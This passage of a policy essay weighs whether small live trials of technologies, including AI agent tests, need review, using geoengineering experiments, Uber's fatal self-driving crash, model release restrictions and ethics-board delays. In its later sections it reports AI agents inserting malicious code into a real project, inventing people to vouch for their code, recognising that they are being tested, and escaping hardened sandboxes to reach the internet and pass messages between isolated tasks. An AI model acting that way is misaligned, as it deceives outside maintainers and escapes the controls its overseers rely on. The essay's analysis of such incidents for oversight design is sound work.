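Keith's experiment became SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, which he planned with the Harvard chemist Frank Keutsch. A balloon about 20 kilometres up would release up to about 2 kilograms of a mineral such as calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, creating a plume roughly a kilometre long and 100 metres wide. Instruments would measure how the particles behaved.

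SCoPEx would have been far below the lower threshold. Even if the plume had blocked all sunlight over an area of that size for a full day, the global annual average would have changed by about 0.0000000002 watts per square metre, less than one five-thousandth of that threshold.

SCoPEx's first planned flight, from northern Sweden in June 2021, would have only tested equipment and released nothing. But in February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project demanding that it stop. They objected that nobody had consulted them, that the technology could have catastrophic consequences, and that it could weaken efforts to cut emissions. The project's advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the team had engaged with the Swedish public, and the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew. SCoPEx never flew,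 and Harvard announced its end in March 2024. Keith had moved to the University of Chicago by then, so opposition may not have been the only reason.

A month later, a University of Washington team began spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of the USS Hornet, a former aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. The researchers wanted to see whether their machine could make particles of the right size, and didn't intend to alter any clouds. City officials had not known about the experiment in advance and ordered the team to stop. The city's consultants later concluded that the spray posed no measurable health risk to the surrounding community, but in June the city council voted unanimously not to let the experiment resume.

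The council seems to have objected at least as much to the lack of notice as to the technology. The researchers had told very few people about the test, apparently because they expected protests. E&E News later reported that the researchers had also been planning a much larger experiment, over an area of ocean bigger than Puerto Rico. An assessment of the Alameda spray could have been accurate without mentioning the lack of notice or the larger experiment.

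Neither case shows that opposition will stop every harmless climate experiment. Researchers have carried out small outdoor tests elsewhere, including cloud-brightening trials over the Great Barrier Reef, and unopposed tests rarely make the news.

### ARIA's outdoor experiments

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body, requires outdoor experiments in its £56.8 million climate-cooling programme to have small effects, but still reviews them. Under ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance*, the experiments must be limited in size and release no toxic materials, and their effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible.

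An experiment that meets these conditions still has to pass several stages:

1. The team identifies the communities that the experiment might affect, along with any permits it needs.
2. ARIA pays the team to consult local people, who can help to design the experiment. If local support is insufficient, ARIA puts the experiment on hold.
3. The team obtains an independent environmental and legal assessment and shares it with the community.
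4. An independent committee examines the whole plan and recommends approval or changes. If a revised plan is still inadequate, it can recommend that ARIA refuse the money.
5. ARIA's chief executive decides, and publishes the committee's letter with a reply before the experiment starts.

The chief executive can reject the committee's advice but has to explain why, and the committee's members can criticise the decision in public. The committee has no veto, but it has more leverage than the University of Zurich's ethics committee had over the Reddit experiment.

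Five projects plan outdoor experiments, according to a 2026 ARIA information response, but at the time of another response that year, ARIA had finalised assessments for only one. That project pumps seawater from beneath Arctic sea ice onto its surface to see whether the ice thickens. A strainer keeps fish out of the pump, according to SRM360's *ARIA-funded Outdoor Experiments*. On 9 December 2025, the Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee (2025) recommended funding the project, provided that ARIA confirmed the team had followed all relevant laws, including those on Indigenous rights, and that the team kept engaging with local communities. ARIA's chief executive replied nine days later, according to *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (ARIA, 2025).

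In April 2026, ARIA (2026) repeated that the programme's planned outdoor experiments would go ahead only if they passed every stage. Too few reviews have been completed to know whether the process prevents the kind of conflict that ended SCoPEx. The process covers only research that ARIA funds, so a company using its own money could release particles without going through it, although national laws might still apply.

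### What carries over to AI

Small trials can have effects far beyond their boundaries, but this depends more on the organism than on the size of the plot. The frost bacteria had no known advantage over neighbouring bacteria and caused no known problems. Bentgrass could spread by seed, pollen and creeping stems, and someone who knew its biology predicted what would happen. A 10-acre limit would have done little to distinguish the two.

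This lesson applies to AI agents with internet access, even though most of them don't reproduce. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenge, for example, later agents used what earlier ones had left online. Switching off an agent doesn't remove files that strangers have already copied. The lesson applies much less to a chatbot that can only send text to the person using it. The chatbot's direct effects, like those of the sea salt in Alameda, depend mostly on the scale of the release and who is exposed.

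It is less clear how much AI tests would face opposition based on what they might lead to. SCoPEx is the best evidence for this kind of opposition, since a flight that released nothing could hardly have harmed anyone. The frost bacteria trials suggest that such opposition can fade. Rifkin wanted a worldwide moratorium on releasing engineered bacteria, but by 1988 the later trials attracted little attention. In Alameda, fear of the technology is difficult to separate from anger about the secrecy.

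Many small live tests of AI use models that companies already sell. A council that stopped a start-up from trying a booking agent on 200 customers would do almost nothing to slow AI development, whereas stopping an early cloud-brightening test might slow the development of cloud brightening. Complaints about AI tests, such as those from the Reddit users and Rob Pike, have also mostly been about the tests themselves.

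Opposition to the technology a test could lead to is more relevant when the test is a real step towards something new, such as an unreleased agent that runs its own experiments or a system designed to persuade people without their noticing. Even if the organisers are right that the test will affect nobody outside it, measuring its effects could not settle whether anyone should build the system. People who want a say in that decision would first need to know that the test was happening.

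## Did earlier limited trials of AI stay limited?

AI companies have often promised to keep a trial within limits. Some said that a person would watch the system and step in, and others said that only approved people could use it. In the worst known failure of such a promise, a self-driving car killed a pedestrian while its supervisor was watching television on her phone.

### Uber's supervised cars

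In December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California requires for testing autonomous vehicles. Uber argued that it didn't need the permit because its cars required constant monitoring by a person and so didn't meet the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle (Fortune, 2017).

The permit cost only $150, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said it could issue one in less than 72 hours, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016). A week after the launch, the department revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (2016) reports that the department did this because the registrations didn't mark the cars as test vehicles. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona. KQED notes that the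 governor there, Doug Ducey, was a vocal supporter of Uber and of self-driving technology.

Arizona didn't ask developers to apply before testing. A 2015 executive order required only that somebody, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary. Uber accepted California's permit requirement in March 2017 and received a permit for two cars and 48 backup drivers, according to KTVU's *Uber self-driving cars to return to California streets* (2017). But it kept testing in Arizona, and by March 2018 it had 40 cars and 254 operators in Tempe.

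On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of those cars was driving itself around an 11.2-mile test loop when Elaine Herzberg pushed her bicycle across the road, some distance from the nearest crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

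- About 6 seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.
- At 5.6 seconds, the car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then changed its mind several times. With each change it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been before, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber also hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.
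- At 1.2 seconds, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over.
- At 0.2 seconds, the wait ended. The software was designed not to brake hard if this would only soften a collision.
- At 0.02 seconds, the operator began to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

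Uber had removed two safeguards that might have saved Herzberg. One was the Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber disabled during tests because its radar and the radar in Uber's system could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre got similar results with a real car and a dummy.

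The second safeguard was another employee, who rode in each car with the driver until autumn 2017. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for making notes and removed the second employee, which allowed it to run more cars.

### How the supervision failed

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The operator spent about a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. She had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode.

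Her behaviour clearly broke Uber's rules, but the NTSB also considered it a typical effect of "automation complacency". People are bad at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as the failures become rarer. A human supervisor may therefore become a weaker safeguard as the system improves. The same problem could affect someone who has already approved 200 of an AI agent's actions that day.

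Uber had good reason to suspect that its operators weren't always watching the road. Supervisors rarely checked the videos Uber recorded of them, but still identified 18 operators who broke the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also managed safety.

The trial's previous record would have looked impressive in an application for an exemption, but it could not have shown that Uber's test cars were anywhere near as safe as ordinary ones. The cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, which is 560,000 miles if every trip covered the whole loop. With no deaths in that distance, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 540 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with a rate of a little over one for ordinary American traffic.

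### Would a permit have prevented the death?

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's own crossing, which drugs may have influenced. Whether she would have lived if Arizona had required a permit depends on the permit's terms.

A permit like California's probably wouldn't have been enough. California required trained operators, earlier testing in controlled conditions, and someone either driving or actively monitoring the car. Uber's operator had completed a three-week training programme and had instructions to keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake. Uber could truthfully have described all of this in an application, and it had obtained a Californian permit the year before.

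Pennsylvania's guidance comes much closer. It asks applicants how they will deal with inattentive operators, and for tests above 25 mph it expects either a second person in the front seat or enhanced training for a single operator. The state sent questions back to all of its first six applicants before approving them. But Pennsylvania published this guidance four months after the crash, and officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced it. The state had no guidance when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash, so it would be unfair to assume that a reviewer in 2017 would have asked the same questions.

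A permit could also have limited the number of cars. California's permit covered two, while Uber had 40 in Tempe, and fewer cars would have meant fewer chances of a crash. However, Uber could have asked to test more cars or moved to another state, since 21 states still had no rules for testing self-driving cars in June 2019. California's rule got the unpermitted cars off San Francisco's streets within a week, but the risk moved to people in Arizona.

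On balance, a review would have had a fair chance of preventing the death if the reviewer had asked what would happen when the operator looked away. Uber had made practical changes to address this by the time it resumed testing nine months later. It had put a second person back in the car, changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and installed a camera that sounded an alert if the driver stopped watching the road. This is a judgement about one case, and the NTSB says that no comprehensive study has examined whether state rules for these tests work.

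Seventeen days before the Uber crash, Arizona issued an executive order that required a written statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside, but not from companies testing with a supervisor in the car. No state official checked whether the supervisors were monitoring the cars. Arizona suspended Uber's tests after the crash, but other companies could still test there the same way when the NTSB published its report 20 months later.

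The NTSB recommended that Arizona require applications and have experts evaluate them. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, to make developers submit safety self-assessments before testing, and to evaluate those assessments. Only 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, although 62 had permits in California.

NHTSA (2020) declined, saying that developers had reached no consensus on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to improve transparency and safety. AI companies could make the same argument about reviews of live tests, and it has some force, because a reviewer without agreed standards may be arbitrary. But asking who checks the operator doesn't require a consensus on how to measure a car's perception. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*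 says there are still no federal risk-management requirements for testing on public roads, and that many of the voluntary reports lack meaningful safety information.

### Today's exemption for test vehicles

The United States has a federal exemption for test vehicles that don't meet federal safety standards, for instance because they have no steering wheel. It would not have applied to Uber's Volvo, which met all of those standards. Disabling the car's emergency braking didn't change that, because no standard required emergency braking.

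Manufacturers can use two main routes:

| | Automated Vehicle Exemption Program | Part 555 exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research, demonstrations and certain other uses | Making and selling vehicles for a limited period, usually two or three years |
| Limit | Terms of the individual exemption | 2,500 vehicles a year |
| Who qualifies | Importers and, since April 2025, makers of US-built vehicles | Manufacturers that meet one of four legal grounds |
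| Review | NHTSA considers the vehicle's overall safety and the purpose of the exemption | NHTSA decides after public notice and comment |

The first route used to be open only to imported vehicles. NHTSA exempted 347 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2024. It opened the route to US-built vehicles in 2025, and the US Department of Transportation said the change would let companies develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, received the first demonstration exemption for US-built vehicles.

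The second route is for commercial deployment. NHTSA (2025) announced in June that it would process these exemptions faster and adjust its oversight as each deployment progressed. Autobody News reported the limit of 2,500 in *NHTSA Streamlines Exemption Process for Automated Vehicle Development*. CBT News reported that only one company had received such an exemption for an automated vehicle by then, and that applicants still had to show that their vehicles were at least as safe as compliant ones. In a later package of changes, NHTSA said it would update its guidance again and write a rule allowing exemptions to cover vehicles built before the exemption took effect.

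These changes made the review quicker and opened it to more companies, but NHTSA still examines the vehicle. Companies must also report crashes. Smart Cities Dive reports that, since June 2025, they have had five days to report serious crashes, while reports of milder ones are due monthly. An exemption here is permission to break a design rule after a review, so it is a poor precedent for letting AI tests skip review altogether.

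The programme also has a gap, in that federal regulators scrutinise a vehicle with an unusual design before it goes on the road, but usually not an ordinary car running experimental software, although a state may require approval. In Herzberg's case the software failed to recognise her, and software is harder to check than hardware.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

Supervision is one way to limit a trial. Another is to limit who gets the system. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of text, and said it would not release the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It published a small version instead and released larger ones over the next nine months:

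| Date in 2019 | Version released, by number of parameters | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model's writing could be good enough to misuse, and OpenAI was unsure that holding it back was right |
| May | 355 million | Selected partners would get the larger versions to study misuse and detection |
| August | 774 million | In one study, 72% of a group of readers found its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles |
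| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Readers found it only slightly more credible than the August version, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

(Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model with more of them is usually more capable.)

OpenAI's staged release mostly kept its own files under its control. It shared the larger versions with a few research groups under legal agreements, and no group is known to have leaked them. Each stage also gave OpenAI a chance to look for problems before the next release, which it couldn't undo.

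But OpenAI couldn't stop others from building the same thing. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In practice, the limit lasted about six months. It lasted that long partly because training such a model was expensive and partly because some people who could have done it chose not to publish.

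The lack of visible misuse of GPT-2 is reassuring but not conclusive. OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, and someone using the model to write fake reviews had no reason to announce it. The original fears may also have been exaggerated. If so, the trial would have been harmless without any limits, and its good outcome tells us little about how well the limits worked.

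### LLaMA's first week

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers at universities, companies, governments and charities could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. The licence prohibited commercial use. Approved researchers downloaded the model files to their own machines instead of using the models on Meta's servers.

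About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it could not delete the ones people already had. Within weeks, a programmer had written software that ran a version on an ordinary laptop, and a team at Stanford had trained the smallest model to follow instructions for less than $600.

Meta's approval process checked who received the files, but only the licence restricted what recipients did with them, so one person willing to break it was enough to spread them beyond the approved group. Meta said at the time that it still thought its strategy balanced responsibility and openness, and in July it released the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

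No disaster followed the leak, and many researchers benefited from it. But the access rules don't explain this outcome, because a more dangerous model would have leaked just as easily.

### Restricted models in 2026

By 2026, AI companies were restricting access to models because of what the models could do to computer systems. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected partners such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco. The programme included 40 companies, according to Business Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos breached! Unauthorised access raises security concerns*. By June, the preview had gone to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

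The restriction on Anthropic's Mythos model failed on the first day. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private Discord channel got in using the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, along with information from a data leak at another company. They also made what Business Today calls an "educated guess" about where Anthropic hosted the model. The group said it could reach other unreleased models too.

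The intruders reportedly built simple websites and didn't attack anyone. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no sign that its own systems were affected. Anthropic was lucky, because a criminal group could have used the same credentials for the kind of hacking that had led it to restrict the model.

Each organisation added to a trial gives outsiders another possible way to get access. If each had an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of letting an outsider use its access, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%, with 40 organisations and about 78% with 150. A trial with 150 organisations can still look restricted because they are a tiny share of the world's companies.

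Anthropic had a big advantage over Meta because it kept the model on servers it controlled and could withdraw access afterwards. In June it released two versions of a newer model, as iTnews reports in *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and handed sensitive requests to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners. Days later, Anthropic had to withdraw access on a much larger scale than before, suspending all access to both versions to comply with a US government order that cited national security, according to Moon (2026), in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

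*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the older preview after the US order, but the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. The order shows that a hosted model can be withdrawn from almost everyone at once, and that the organisers don't always decide who stays in a trial.

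OpenAI has divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. The version it released in September 2026 refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. No leak of those capabilities seems to have become public, but the arrangement is very new, and OpenAI plans to admit more users. Given the Mythos intrusion, a few weeks without a known leak are not proof that access will stay limited.

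An access list can keep criminals away from a dangerous model, but even a perfectly enforced list doesn't limit what the model does for the people on it. The UK AI Security Institute was an authorised user of Mythos 5 when the model tried to put malicious code into a real software project.

### What kept each trial limited

| Trial | Planned limit | What happened | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
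| Uber in Tempe | A supervisor | She wasn't watching, and a pedestrian died | Nothing in time, although the car's own brakes might have |
| GPT-2 | Withheld files, and contracts with a few partners | No known leak, but others built a copy | The cost of training, some restraint by others, and perhaps the model's modest abilities |
| LLaMA | An approval process and a licence | The files leaked in about a week | Luck, since the model wasn't especially dangerous |
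| Claude Mythos Preview | Approved partners with login details | Outsiders got in on the first day | Luck in who they were, and Anthropic's control of the servers |
| GPT-6 Astra's cyber features | Filters for the public and a small group of testers | No known leak so far | Too early to tell |

Human supervision and contracts both depended on people doing what they had promised. Uber's operator broke a rule that her employer rarely enforced, and a single leak was enough to make LLaMA's licence ineffective. The groups that signed contracts for GPT-2 seem to have kept to them, but there were only a few such groups, and they had little to gain from a leak.

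Technical barriers worked better where organisers kept them in place. Anthropic could shut off Mythos 5 within days of its release, whereas Meta couldn't recall LLaMA. But organisers can also switch barriers off for convenience, as Uber did with the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. An exemption application that mentioned only the human supervisor would have been accurate, but would have left out the safeguard that might have saved Herzberg's life.

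## What does review cost, and what would an exemption gain?

A review might have prevented Elaine Herzberg's death, but reviewers also delay projects that would not have hurt anyone. People who favour exemptions argue that the resulting loss is large and easy to overlook, because nobody investigates a useful test that came too late or never happened.

Nobody seems to have measured what it costs to review a live test of AI. The best evidence comes from medical research, where ethics boards have reviewed low-risk studies for decades.

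### Delays and staff time

*Operational Research to Support Rapid Evidence-Based Responses to Outbreaks* looks back at 16 studies from the Covid-19 pandemic that were meant to inform policymakers. Getting all the necessary approvals took between 14 and 135 days, with a median of 77. Ethics review was the slowest step, at a median of 50 days. Where a study also needed approval from a ministry, a regulator or its own institution, those steps together took a median of 20 days.

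The delay also depends heavily on who does the review. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* follows one study of critically ill patients through ethics review in 18 countries between 2005 and 2007. Nine countries approved it within a month, while six took more than six months. Hungary took over two years, and by then it was too late to recruit hospitals there. *The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research* cites a British study from 1996 in which 36 review bodies took from 6 to 208 days.

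Half the countries can approve a study in a month, so the extra five months elsewhere probably added little protection, though some of the slower committees may have asked better questions. These figures are also old. UK committees now have to give an opinion within 60 days, and according to *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?*, they were consistently meeting that limit by about 2016.

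Staff time seems to be a smaller burden than delay. *Time and costs of the ethics approval process for retrospective studies* (Linderkamp, Papazacharias and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each application takes the applicants 4 to 10 hours and the committee in Hanover, Germany, 4.5 to 8.5 hours, for a total of 8.5 to 18.5 hours. These applications are for studies that only look back at existing records. The figures are rough guesses, because the researchers asked ChatGPT and Gemini to estimate them and didn't time anybody.

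Delays this long would be much worse for AI tests, which run on a shorter schedule. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, and that security experts cited them widely. Irregular's teams usually have two or three days for an evaluation. If either had to wait 50 days for a review board's decision, the results would often arrive after customers had started using the model.

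Reviewers who understand AI are also scarce. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive only about $10 million this year, according to The Star. If its staff had to review the test plan for every museum chatbot, they would have less time to review agents that can break into computers.

Approvals may also need frequent renewal. After the Astra models solved Zero Energy, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, Help Net Security reports. A company that reviewed its agent test last year may have to review it again. But an exemption based on last year's evidence would go out of date just as quickly, and without a review this might go unnoticed.

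### Do faster tracks work?

Most of these complaints are about speed, so a quicker review would answer them without removing the check. But procedures meant to speed up review haven't always done so. Twelve of the 16 Covid study teams used expedited review, and it didn't shorten the wait. They blamed, among other things, how often committees met and how little the members knew about this kind of research. Centralising the decision didn't clearly help in the European study either. Countries with a central process took a median of one month and the others took two, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.57).

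The UK's proportionate review is more promising in principle. The Health Research Authority, which runs the country's committees, sends studies that raise no material ethical issues to a small sub-committee that aims to decide within 21 days instead of 60. There seems to be little public evidence on how often the sub-committee misses a problem that a full committee would have caught.

*Improving the process of research ethics review* links slow reviews to incomplete applications, weak administrative support, badly trained reviewers and the number of submissions. The consequences include hospitals withdrawing from multi-site trials. An exemption would reduce the number of submissions, but organisations could fix the other causes without exempting anything. For a small agent trial, an on-call security engineer with the authority to say no might be enough.

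Nobody knows how much harm ethics boards prevent. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of US boards and found a good deal of evidence that boards are inconsistent, but none on how well they protect participants. Critics can count the days that review takes, while defenders have no comparable count of injuries prevented. The lack of evidence doesn't mean that the benefit is zero, but supporters of review can't assume that it is large.

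### The Michigan checklist

The best-known case of review obstructing something useful began in Michigan's intensive care units in the mid-2000s. Central lines, the tubes doctors put into patients' large veins, can cause deadly infections. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues introduced a five-step checklist for doctors there: wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use sterile drapes and clothing, avoid the groin where possible, and remove lines the patient no longer needed.

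In 2006, the team reported results from 103 units. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The average, which a few units with high rates pulled up, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The study had no control group, and when England later ran a similar programme, infections were also falling in units that hadn't joined yet. The checklist may therefore explain only part of the drop, but it was cheap and there was little reason to think it could hurt anybody.

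Johns Hopkins's ethics board had decided that the project was exempt. But after a complaint, the Office for Human Research Protections, the federal agency that enforces the Common Rule, concluded in 2007 that the team was doing research on human subjects. That required a board's review and, unless a board waived it, the patients' consent. In December, the surgeon Atul Gawande wrote in the New York Times that Johns Hopkins had halted the programme in Michigan, along with plans to extend it to New Jersey and Rhode Island. The checklist only reminded doctors of things they were already supposed to do, but the project raised a legal problem because the team had measured whether the checklist worked.

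The agency reversed its position in February 2008 and said that hospitals could keep using the checklist and tracking infections, because they were now doing so to improve care and not for research. It added that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent.

This is a strong argument against slow and confusing review, but a weaker one for having no review. Even after its reversal, the agency thought the original study should have had a quick review. The programme also stalled because Johns Hopkins had relied on an exemption that the agency later rejected. If the boundaries of an AI exemption were equally unclear, a company might save two weeks at the start and lose several months when somebody challenged its use of the exemption.

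The people at risk were also different. Michigan's patients stood to benefit from the checklist themselves, and their doctors were responsible for them. A software maintainer who receives malicious code from a test agent has no one with that kind of responsibility for them, and will probably never benefit from the results.

### Deploying to millions, testing on a hundred

The Michigan case is an example of a wider asymmetry. A company can change a feature for millions of users without ethics review, while a university researcher needs approval to try the same change on a hundred people. The researcher exposes far fewer people to the change and is much more likely to find out whether it harms them. Organisations will deploy without testing if the rules make testing harder than deploying.

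The same thing happens in schools. *Terracotta*, a paper about a tool for running experiments on learning, points out that a teacher who tries something new on a whole class exposes the students to the same risk of inferior teaching as a controlled experiment would. But the teacher has no comparison group and has to judge his or her own idea. Schools tend to praise this as professional development.

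This is probably the best argument for an exemption, and for some AI tests it seems right. Suppose a bank may legally give all its customers a chatbot with either of two greetings. It would be silly to require a board's approval before the bank gives each greeting to half its customers and counts the complaints.

But the argument only works if the organisation could properly deploy what it is testing. AISI ran its hacking challenge with the developers' filters off, which made it more dangerous than ordinary use of the same models. The lack of review for ordinary use therefore didn't justify skipping review of the test. The same applies to tests of an unreleased model, or of a familiar model with new permissions.

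The asymmetry also doesn't show whether tests should get less review or launches should get more. If a company can give a million people an agent with email access without anyone asking what it might do to their contacts, one could equally conclude that the launch needs a review.

### Why people object to experiments

Public objections to a test can be a poor guide to its risk, as Michelle Meyer and colleagues showed in 2019 in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, which was close to the Michigan case, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and either prints it on the back of their badges or hangs it up as a poster. In a third version, the director randomly assigns patients to one method or the other to find out which works better. Participants rated the badges and the posters as fairly appropriate, but rated the experiment lower than either. The researchers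 found the same pattern in several other fields.

Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion", after A/B tests, in which a company shows different users different versions of something. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, which summarises her work, notes that social media users rarely know they are in such a test, and that the risk is usually minimal. But people can be furious when they find out. Facebook was already adjusting everybody's news feed in 2012, when it altered the feeds of about 689,000 users for a week to see whether emotions were contagious. There was an outcry when the results came out two years later.

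Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn suggested that Meyer's result could arise without any aversion to experiments. Suppose half the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 1, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy then averages 3. If everyone rates the experiment the same as the policy they like less, it averages 1, even though nobody objects to experimenting itself. In 2020, Patrick Heck, Meyer and colleagues tested this by asking each participant to rate both policies and the experiment. Many still rated the experiment below the policy they liked less, so at least some of the aversion appears to be real.

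An organiser could fairly cite this research against a reviewer who wanted to block a test only because people might complain. The research doesn't justify testing things that people would reject even outside a test. The rules of r/ChangeMyView banned undisclosed AI comments, so its users' anger about the Zurich experiment was not an A/B illusion. A reviewer can apply this distinction by asking whether outsiders would accept the tested behaviour if it became normal.

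### What live tests add to simulations

Organisers of live tests also argue that simulations miss some behaviour. AISI says its July incident was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specifically prompting for them. Nobody had thought to write a simulation in which the agent invented people to vouch for its code. In Project Vend, real customers talked a shopkeeping model into discounts that a scripted customer might never have asked for.

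But neither discovery required a lighter review or the absence of one. If AISI had blocked the agent's outgoing messages and watched the run, it would still have seen the agent trying to send them, without bothering the project's maintainers. The live test raised the question, but AISI measured the behaviour much better in its later simulations.

Simulations have also become fairly realistic. AISI's Zero Energy network has separate areas for the fictional company's offices, management and research, with single sign-on, encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on each machine. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network. Running it then costs little, with a median of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security.

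Zero Energy still has no security staff who might notice an intruder, no real users, no cloud services for managing logins and none of the old, half-forgotten software that most organisations have. The National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the result as proof that a model could get past a capable security team. A live test could help to answer that question without involving outsiders. A company could volunteer its own network and defenders, as companies already do when they hire people to attack them.

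It has also become harder to hide from models that they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed environments had identified the institute by name and inferred an operator's identity, despite measures to prevent this. Good behaviour in such a test is less reassuring because the agent may have detected that it was being tested.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a controlled test can only show the least that a system can do. In one set of security tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several attempts. Real-world conditions can also bring out abilities that evaluators missed. That is a reason to run live tests, but it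 weakens the case for exempting them from review. If earlier tests can't establish the most that a system can do, the organisers of a live test have little basis for claiming that its effect will be negligible.

Calling something a simulation does not make it safe. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an "offline world" that the company had built for training and testing its most advanced models. OpenAI reported that it had its strongest models attack the boundaries, and that they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. This kind of checking also costs money, but at least the organisers pay for it rather than outsiders.

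### What failed tests cost

Skipping a review saves time only if the test goes well. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, says AISI was able to resume most of its evaluation work that week. If the pause began when staff stopped the runs on 28 July, it lasted about 65 days, longer than the UK's limit for a full ethics review. Several teams spent that time tightening internet access, building live monitoring and redesigning the tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

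CNA reports that Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks" after its own incidents, and briefly halted internal ones. Before resuming, Anthropic built a filter that detects when a model unexpectedly gets online or tries to break out of a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, as part of a broader effort. If they worked 40 hours a week, that is 6,000 hours a week, or enough time to review about 320 of the Hanover applications at the high end of the estimate. The comparison is crude, because reviewing a hacking test would take much longer than reviewing a study of old dental records, and Anthropic had other reasons to improve its security.

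A little arithmetic shows which kinds of review could pay for themselves. If a review delays each test by d days and a failure causes a 65-day pause, the review breaks even when it prevents one such pause in every 65 ÷ d tests:

| Delay per test | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| Half a day | One pause prevented in 130 tests |
| 2 days | One in about 32 |
| 50 days (the Covid median) | One in 1.3, or about three in every four tests |

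A 50-day review of every test would therefore be nowhere near worthwhile for the organisers. A half-day check could be worthwhile, even if most tests were harmless and the reviewer sometimes missed a problem. The calculation probably understates the case for review a little, because reviews can overlap with other preparation, whereas a pause can stop many tests at once. But it overstates the case if AISI would have needed the new safeguards anyway, because an early review would then only have moved some of the work forward.

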